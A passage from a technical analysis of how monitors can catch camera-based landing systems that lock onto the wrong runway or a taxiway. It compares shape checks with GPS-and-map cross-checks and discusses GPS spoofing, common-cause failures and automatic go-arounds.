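The general reason, according to Beyer Bruvik and colleagues, is that any error in the corners that matches the effect of moving the aircraft goes entirely into the position estimate and leaves the residual unchanged. If all such errors were possible, the position error would have no finite limit. RAIM avoids this problem by assuming that only a few measurements are faulty at once. With four corners and an unknown attitude, the method can allow for only one faulty corner, but detecting a neighbouring runway instead of the intended one makes all four wrong.

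A taxiway is easier to reject because it has different proportions. For a camera looking along the centreline, the widths of the near and far ends in pixels must satisfy

1/w_far − 1/w_near = L/(fW),

where L is the runway's length and W its width in feet. The distance to the runway cancels out, so this check depends only on the ratio of length to width. The table applies it to several surfaces, assuming that each corner has an error of about one pixel. The misfit is the amount that the wrong shape adds to the test statistic, and normal errors add about 2 more on average. The threshold is 23.

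| Surface the network marks | Distance from threshold | Misfit | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel runway of the same size | Any | 0 | Passes |
| Parallel runway 150 ft wide and 7,500 ft long | Any | 0 | Passes |
| Parallel runway 604 ft shorter | 1 nautical mile | 6 | Passes |
| Taxiway 75 ft wide and 10,000 ft long | 3 nautical miles | 10 | Passes |
| The same taxiway | 2 nautical miles | 35 | Fails |
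| The same taxiway | 1 nautical mile | 206 | Fails |

The runway measuring 150 ft by 7,500 ft passes the shape test because it has the same proportions as the stored one, but the computer would place the aircraft a third too far away and a third too high. The taxiway also passes, because from 3 nautical miles its corners are too close together in the image for the test to measure its shape well. Its best-fitting position is almost three times too far away and more than six times too high. A radio altimeter would immediately reveal the height error.

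The runway that is 604 ft shorter produces the same image as the artificial error in the first experiment, which placed the far end 604 ft too close. That error stood out clearly in Valentin's plot, but the shorter runway passes here. This may be partly because LARD contains runways of many lengths, and 604 ft changes the proportions of a short runway much more than those of a long one. The paper does not break down the result by length or distance, so it is unclear how well it would hold for a long runway seen from a mile away.

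A reliable attitude from the inertial sensors makes the test stricter, because only the three position coordinates remain unknown and five of the eight measurements are redundant. The threshold for the same false-alarm rate rises to 31, but the shorter runway's misfit rises from 6 to about 56, so the test would reject it. A known heading would also expose a runway that points in another direction, which the computer could otherwise fit by estimating a wrong heading for the aircraft. But a parallel runway of the same size still fits perfectly, because the aircraft's attitude is the same on both approaches.

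Marking more points doesn't solve the problem either, though it helps with other errors. Beyer Bruvik and colleagues calculated a protection level, a limit that the position error should have only a very small probability of exceeding, for a simulated runway 50 m wide and 3 km long. At 1 km from the runway, the limit on the distance error fell from over 400 m with four points to under 26 m with 30. The limit on the sideways error was about 2.5 m at 2 km when the attitude was known. These limits assume that at most one point is faulty and that each point fails once in 10,000 images, a rate not based on data. A system that had marked the wrong parallel runway could therefore report a sideways error limit of 2.5 m when the true error was 213 m.

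### Which errors need an outside position

A position from another source removes this ambiguity. In the example, GPS would put the aircraft 700 ft left of the cleared centreline while the camera system put it on the centreline. The GPS position that Honeywell's runway alerts use is precise enough to make a 700 ft disagreement obvious.

Dario's ODD monitor already makes a similar comparison by checking a position from a GPS-like sensor against the cone around a runway. If that runway is the cleared one, an aircraft lined up with a parallel runway 700 ft away leaves the cone about 9,000 ft from the threshold, 38 seconds before reaching it at 140 knots. For a taxiway 407 ft away, as at Seattle, the aircraft leaves the cone about 4,800 ft from the threshold, with 20 seconds left, which is about as much warning as Honeywell's "Caution Taxiway" gives. The cone's 4-degree limit describes a normal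 approach. A designer who wanted to separate neighbouring surfaces could choose a narrower limit, but it would cause more nuisance alerts on angled approaches.

The experiment could not show this benefit because each image's recorded position was relative to the runway the aircraft was actually approaching. It never tested the monitor on an aircraft approaching a runway other than the one it was cleared for.

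The table compares the two checks, assuming that the computer holds the correct clearance unless the row states otherwise.

| Error | Shape check | Comparison with GPS and the map |
|---|---|---|
| One corner badly misplaced | Often catches it | Catches it if the position shifts far enough |
| Taxiway marked as the runway | Catches it close in | Catches it |
| Wrong parallel runway of the same size | Misses it | Catches it |
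| Wrong parallel runway of another length | Depends on the difference and the camera | Catches it |
| Wrong runway entered in the computer, and the aircraft flies to it | Misses it | Misses it |

Garmin's "Check Runway" also has the weakness in the last row. GPS can also be wrong, and a fault that affected both the camera system and the GPS position would be a common-cause failure.

Recent work combines vision and GPS mainly to improve the position estimate. In the system that Klushyn and colleagues describe, the filter receives the camera's position and its uncertainty along with the other sensors' readings. Their description of this step doesn't cover what happens if the camera and GPS disagree by the distance between two runways. A filter that only weighted each source by its stated uncertainty would let a perfect fit to the wrong runway pull the combined position towards that runway,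 because such a fit has a small uncertainty. The filter would need a rule to reject any reading too far from the others and alert the crew.

*PASS* (2026) also reports that existing resources are insufficient for reproducible research that connects runway detection with navigation and checks on its reliability. It presents a simulator for precision approaches, not a monitor, that generates camera images, inertial measurements and the aircraft's true position relative to the runway.

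A first test of wrong-surface approaches could use LARD's public image generator, which accepts any runway whose corner coordinates a user enters. Researchers could generate approaches to one of two parallel runways, give each kind of monitor the stored corners of the other runway, and count how often it flags a mismatch. They could also generate approaches to a taxiway by entering its corners.

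## How independent a map-based check of learned perception can be

Comparing a vision system's position with GPS and a runway map exposes a wrong-surface error only if the same fault has not affected both sides of the comparison. The check's value therefore depends heavily on how often such common-cause failures occur.

### The argument from aviation practice

After flight 759, the NTSB called for cockpit position information "independent of, and dissimilar from" the ILS backup. Two sources are independent if a failure of one makes a failure of the other no more likely. They are dissimilar if they work on different principles. Eyesight and the ILS are dissimilar because one depends on light and the other on radio beams. On flight 759 they were not independent, because the same two tired pilots had to set up the ILS and interpret the lights. In a 1994 NTSB study, crew members awake for more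 than 11 hours made more procedural and tactical decision errors than those awake for less time. A tired crew is therefore more likely to skip the tuning step and to accept a taxiway as a runway.

A map check needs no tuning, and it is good at detecting that something is missing, which the NTSB pointed out is hard for people to notice. The taxiway at San Francisco had no approach lights, no touchdown-zone lights and no edge lights along its full length. Honeywell's taxiway alert tests for the absence of a runway ahead.

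The same reasoning applies to a camera. The captain of the Delta flight that landed just before flight 759 told investigators that the straight line of lights from the waiting airliners could be mistaken for centreline lights. A network might make the same mistake, and glare or fog could cause others, but none of these affects a GPS receiver. GPS jamming, likewise, doesn't affect the camera's view. A check built from the network itself lacks this independence. In the monitor experiments, such a check missed most errors when damage to the image impaired the detector.

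The argument is weaker when an aircraft is approaching the wrong parallel runway. In 2018 the NTSB knew of no automated system that had reliably shown it could tell whether an aircraft was lined up with its cleared runway. A camera system, like a map-based check, has to be given the cleared runway.

### What the camera and the map check may share

The camera system and the map check could share four things. For each one, the table gives an error in it that would get past both, and a check outside the aircraft or based on another principle that might still catch the error.

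| Shared element | Error that passes both checks | What might still catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Runway database | The database lists a closed runway as open, or attaches the neighbouring runway's coordinates to the cleared runway's name | A tower alert |
| GPS | A false position is off by the distance between two runways, and the camera system uses GPS to decide where to look | Radar tracking from the ground, or the ILS |
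| Runway chosen in the flight computer | The crew enters the wrong runway and the aircraft flies to it | A tower alert that knows the assigned runway |
| Clearance as heard | The crew hears "left" for "right" and enters what they heard | The controller's check of the readback, or the same tower alert |

An error in a runway's recorded location is less dangerous than an error in its name. If the recorded location is 300 ft off, the position the camera system calculates from it will also be 300 ft off and will disagree with GPS. If the names of two neighbouring runways are swapped, both channels use the other runway's true coordinates, so they agree.

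A GPS error can affect the camera system through a step that the experiments left out. Valentin and colleagues note that a real system typically has to crop the full image to the runway before the network marks its corners. An obvious way to do this is to use GPS and the database to calculate where the runway should appear. Suppose the cleared runway has a parallel of the same size 700 ft to its left, and a false signal moves the GPS position 700 ft to the right. An aircraft lined up with the left runway then appears to be on the cleared centreline. The software crops the image to the area straight ahead, the network marks the left runway, and the position calculated from the camera image matches the false GPS position. Searching the whole image without GPS would keep the camera independent of GPS, but the software would then have to identify the cleared runway among several by itself.

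Airport construction can cause both channels to fail even if they share no components. The rebuilt airport may look different from the network's training images, and the aircraft's map may still show the old layout. Buying the two databases from different suppliers would protect against a copying error by one of them, but not against an error in an airport survey that both used.

The tower's ARV alert depends the least on the aircraft's own data. Its tracks and runway assignments come from the ground, so a wrong entry in the cockpit does not affect it. It would still miss an error that began with the controller, such as assigning a closed runway that nobody had marked as closed. A controller also has to relay its warning, sometimes through a second controller at the radar facility.

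### GPS interference since 2023

There is more evidence about GPS than about any other shared element. Jamming drowns out the satellite signals, so the receiver loses its position. Spoofing replaces them with counterfeit signals, which make the receiver calculate a false position. OPSGROUP, an association of people who work in international flight operations, dated the start of widespread spoofing of civil aircraft to autumn 2023. Its *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024) put the number of spoofed flights at about 300 a day in early 2024 and 1,500 a day by that summer. Most of the interference comes from armed forces in regional conflicts, and the group found no case of a direct attack on a civil aircraft.

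Other counts differ because they measure different things. ABC 17 News reported in 2026 that interference affects around 900 flights a day, citing Benoit Figuet, whose company had supplied OPSGROUP's regional counts. The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, counts losses of GPS signal in its members' flight data. IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) gives 28 losses per 1,000 flights in 2021, 40 in 2023 and a provisional 57 in 2025.

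Boeing's data are the most useful for judging an alert that works only near the runway, because they show how many aircraft still had a problem when they landed. *GNSS RFI* (Murphy, 2026) summarises reports from 841 Boeing 777s and 45 Boeing 787s, mostly between June 2024 and May 2025. The GPS equipment showed symptoms of interference on about 30 percent of their 305,510 flights. Of the affected flights, 72 percent lost the signal, 19 percent had a position error and 9 percent had a wrong date or time.

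The receivers recovered before landing on 92 percent of the affected flights. The other 8 percent were about 2.4 percent of all flights. For position errors the recovery rate was 88 percent, so roughly 2,000 flights, or 0.7 percent of the total, would have landed with the error still present. Some of those errors were in altitude only. The 777 is a long-haul aircraft, and many of these flights crossed the worst-affected regions, so the rates are probably higher than those for airliners in general. The rates also vary widely by place. In the airspace controlled from Ankara, 77 percent of flights in the 777 data showed symptoms.

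None of the 12 regions with the most spoofed flights in OPSGROUP's 2024 snapshot was in the Americas, so the US tower and cockpit alerts encounter much less GPS spoofing than an airliner landing in Cyprus or Israel does. However, IATA lists parts of Argentina and Brazil among the areas with interference.

### What interference does to the alerts

The EGPWS is especially vulnerable to false GPS signals. *Effects of Manipulated GNSS Signals on Aircraft and Mitigation Measures* (2025), from IFALPA, the international federation of airline pilots' associations, reports that the terrain-map functions of such systems use the raw GPS position, whereas other navigation computers blend GPS with inertial sensors and radio beacons. A false position can therefore cause false terrain warnings or prevent real ones. The Wall Street Journal (2024) described an American Airlines Boeing 777 over Pakistan whose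 crew heard "pull up" at 32,000 ft, far above any terrain. OPSGROUP named degraded ground-proximity warnings as its greatest safety concern because the system may keep malfunctioning after the true signal returns.

Honeywell's runway alerts run on the same computer and use the same GPS source, but false signals affect them differently:

- If the receiver loses its position, the alerts stop. OPSGROUP reports that some airliners then display a message that the runway function is unavailable, so the crew can at least know that it has gone.
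- If the false position is many miles away and far from any airport, the taxiway alert stays silent, because it sounds only within 5 nautical miles of a runway in the database.
- If the false position is a few hundred feet to one side, the software may announce a taxiway on a correct approach, or name the cleared runway while the aircraft is lined up with its neighbour.

The taxiway alert also depends on radio altitude, which does not come from GPS, so unlike the false terrain warnings, it should not sound at cruising height. Any false taxiway alert would come just before landing, when the crew has least time to judge it. In Aviation Week's *Spoofing*, Simon Innocent of Honeywell says a quarter of the 6,000 spoofing events the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) reported in 2024 occurred during approach.

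A software safeguard offers limited help against a false position. On the aircraft OPSGROUP describes, the runway function becomes unavailable when the receiver's estimate of its own accuracy is worse than 0.02 nautical miles, about 120 ft. But a spoofed receiver may calculate an acceptable estimate from the counterfeit signals. Murphy warns that spoofing can give misleading guidance without alerting the crew.

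OPSGROUP also received several reports from crews who had almost landed on the wrong parallel runway during visual approaches. Spoofing had shifted the map on their displays, which led them towards the neighbouring runway. These are the closest known cases to the common-cause failure at issue here, because a GPS-based runway alert would have used the same false position that misled the pilots. OPSGROUP's report gives no dates, airports or distances, so it is impossible to tell whether an alert would have sounded.

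### Crews that switch the warnings off

False alarms have led some crews to disable the terrain warnings. According to an FAA presentation, pilots facing repeated false alerts can ignore them or follow the checklist and fly the mandatory evasive manoeuvre, but they cannot mute the voice or turn it down. A manager at a European airline, quoted anonymously in GPS Daily's *False GPS signal surge makes life hard for pilots*, said his crews must fly the manoeuvre the first time. If the warning comes again and they have found no danger, they turn the alarm off. OPSGROUP reports in *GPS Spoofing Risk changes, grows* that false alerts sometimes come hours after the spoofing and that many crews are inhibiting the system.

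These accounts concern terrain warnings, and none gives a rate. Where the airline has fitted a separate switch for the runway calls, pilots can silence the terrain function without silencing those calls. Distrust may still spread to the runway calls, however. IFALPA warns that a pilot who has had a false warning may be tempted to disregard a similar real one later. This effect outlasts the interference, and a check designed to be independent loses some of its value if the people who receive it have learnt to discount it.

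Deselecting GPS in the flight computer does not switch off the receiver, so the EGPWS still receives the false position. According to OPSGROUP, pilots commonly misunderstand this and believe the EGPWS is protected. Boeing is working on an update to make one EGPWS model, the Mark V-A, more resistant to false positions, and Murphy lists authenticated satellite signals and better antennas among the longer-term remedies.

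### What a small shared failure does to the odds

The following figures are invented to show how the calculation works. Suppose a vision system picks the wrong surface on 1 in 10,000 approaches, and the map check misses 1 percent of wrong surfaces. If the two fail independently, an undetected error happens on

1/10,000 × 1/100 = 1 in 1,000,000 approaches.

Now suppose that in 5 percent of the vision errors, the cause also defeats the map check. In the other 95 percent the check misses 1 percent, as before. With e for the vision error rate, b for the share with a common cause and m for the check's ordinary miss rate, the rate of undetected errors is

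e × (b + (1 − b)m) = 0.0001 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 5.95 per million.

A 5 percent chance of shared failure therefore makes undetected errors about six times as common. The table shows the rate per million approaches for other values.

| Share of vision errors with a common cause | Check misses 1% of the rest | Check misses 0.1% of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 5% | 6.0 | 5.1 |
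| 20% | 20.8 | 20.1 |

With shared failures at 5 percent, making the check ten times better lowers the rate only from 6.0 to 5.1. Halving shared failures to 2.5 percent with the original check lowers it from 6.0 to 3.5. An engineer with a limited budget should therefore work on separating the two channels before refining the alert.

If GPS interference disabled the map check on 2.4 percent of flights, as Boeing's data suggest for its long-haul fleet, and the vision system were still used, the rate would rise from 6.0 to about 8.2 per million. An operator could avoid this increase by forbidding camera-guided landings without GPS, but that would rule out the vision system on the flights where it is most useful.

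Measuring b would take many flights. By the rule used earlier for the Seattle tests, engineers would need about 60 vision errors, all caught, to be 95 percent confident that the check misses fewer than 5 percent of them for any reason. If vision errors occurred once in 10,000 approaches, collecting 60 would take about 600,000 approaches. Simulation could supply the errors faster, but it would include only the shared causes its designers had thought of.

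### A warning to the pilots or an automatic go-around

An alert has no effect until a person or an automatic system acts on it. On flight 759, the cues that probably made the crew go around all appeared in the 6 seconds before they did so. The NTSB considered this consistent with the time pilots take to recognise a cue, decide and act. In 6 seconds an airliner at 140 knots covers about 1,400 ft and sinks about 74 ft. An automatic go-around would avoid most of that delay and would not depend on the pilots believing the alert.

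Pilots can also overrule an alert based on what they see out of the window, which helps when an out-of-date map has caused a false alert. But if a taxiway looks like a runway, it may fool the pilots as well as the camera, and they may overrule a correct alert from the map.

False alerts do more harm when the response is automatic. Suppose, again for illustration, that the check sounds on 1 in 10,000 correct approaches. A million approaches would then produce about 100 false alerts and, with the 5 percent shared failure, about 94 real ones. Nearly half the alerts would be genuine, so a crew could reasonably take one seriously. If the same check monitored human pilots, who make about 12 wrong-surface errors in a million landings, at most one alert in nine would be genuine. With an automatic response, each false alert would cause a needless go-around. An airport with 500 landings a day would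 have one every 20 days, which seems tolerable.

Interference would break this pattern, because it affects many aircraft at once. A false signal near an airport could make one arrival after another go around. OPSGROUP reports that aircraft have already climbed without warning in response to false terrain alerts and lost their required separation from others, and that one control centre recorded eight uncoordinated climbs in seven months. Crews have also had to go around from unusual heights such as 4,000 ft, although they usually practise the manoeuvre close to the ground.

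A designer could combine an alert with an automatic go-around. An alert 2 nautical miles from the threshold would sound at about 690 ft. If the pilots had neither gone around nor cancelled it after 15 seconds, the aircraft could begin an automatic go-around at about 500 ft. The crew would have time to cancel a false alert, and the aircraft would still act on a real one if they did not respond. This would not work for an error that begins in the last half-mile, when there is no time for a second stage.

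When two sources disagree, the crew knows that one is wrong but not which. Going around is safe in either case, but the crew then has to choose a source for the next approach. Honeywell advises that neither GPS jamming nor spoofing disables the radio beacons or the position calculated from the inertial sensors alone. The inertial position would drift too far to tell two runways apart. If it drifted by 1 nautical mile an hour, it would be about 3,000 ft off after half an hour, and IATA found that GPS receivers often take longer than that to recover. The ILS is precise enough and is a good third source if the crew tunes it to the cleared runway.

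### What regulators and standards ask of a monitor

Aviation already has a pattern for monitoring a function that engineers cannot fully verify. Dario and colleagues describe the traditional safety monitor, which checks properties that experts have derived from a safety analysis of the whole system and, at a decision point, lets only safe states pass to the next stage. Under ASTM F3269, an industry standard for runtime assurance of aircraft, a monitor similarly watches a complex function and switches to a simpler, trusted one when the complex function is about to cross a safety limit. For a landing system, the limit could be that the aircraft must be lined up with the cleared runway, and the trusted function could be a go-around.

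EASA's guidance on machine learning, as Dario and colleagues report it, starts from the operational design domain (ODD), the intended operating conditions. Safety authorities recommend training data that represent those conditions, and EASA also stresses detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, those unlike the training data. A manufacturer following these recommendations would build the ODD and OOD monitors in the runway experiment. Neither kind is enough to catch a wrong-surface approach, because a parallel runway in clear daylight may be well inside the design conditions and look like the training images.

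Dario and colleagues say a check against redundant sources is usually hard to build for vision, because no straightforward alternative to a neural network exists for interpreting an image. Runways are an exception because they do not move, surveyors have measured them, and GPS can locate the aircraft without using images. A map does not show a vehicle stopped on the runway, so the approach does not extend to obstacles unless they broadcast their positions. Taxiways are only partly covered, and the FAA told the NTSB that mapping them at every airport in its database would be a significant undertaking.

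Valentin and colleagues say that full compliance with the guidance would also require validating the stated uncertainties and the consistency test across diverse operating scenarios, with further studies on real-world images.

### Where the analogy breaks down

A map check compares the aircraft's position with a runway, and the calculation is the same whether pilots or a network are flying the aircraft. The check could work earlier with a camera system, because the software can compare the position estimated from the camera with GPS as soon as the network marks the wrong runway, before the aircraft has turned towards it. With pilots, a cockpit alert has to wait until their mistake shows in the flight path.

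But pilots' mistakes arise from conditions that vary from crew to crew, such as fatigue or a forgotten closure, whereas identical copies of a network installed across a fleet would tend to make the same mistake on the same runway in the same light. If the network failed on one approach in ten to a runway that receives one landing in 1,000, that runway alone could produce an average of one error in 10,000 approaches. If the map for that runway was also out of date, the check could miss all of those errors, even if it worked well elsewhere.

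Pilots also tend to show doubt before they act on it. The flight 759 crew asked the controller about the lights, and the Delta crew ahead of them checked their lateral guidance. Valentin and colleagues point out that a network may be highly confident and badly wrong when a scene differs from its training images. Its stated uncertainty therefore cannot be relied on to give the same warning.

A map check covers only large errors. A GPS resolution of 50 ft is enough to tell a taxiway from a runway, but a runway 150 ft wide extends only 75 ft to each side of its centreline. A camera system that misjudged the aircraft's position by 60 ft to one side could put a wheel off the pavement without failing the map check. Engineers would need another monitor to catch such errors, such as the corner-consistency test or the ILS.

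The 1 percent miss rate and the 5 percent share of common causes used in the calculation are guesses, because the alerts' record does not show how many wrong-surface approaches they missed. The best evidence on shared failure is crew reports of nearly landing on the wrong parallel runway after spoofing, but OPSGROUP does not say how many reports there were, or how many flights with the same interference landed correctly.
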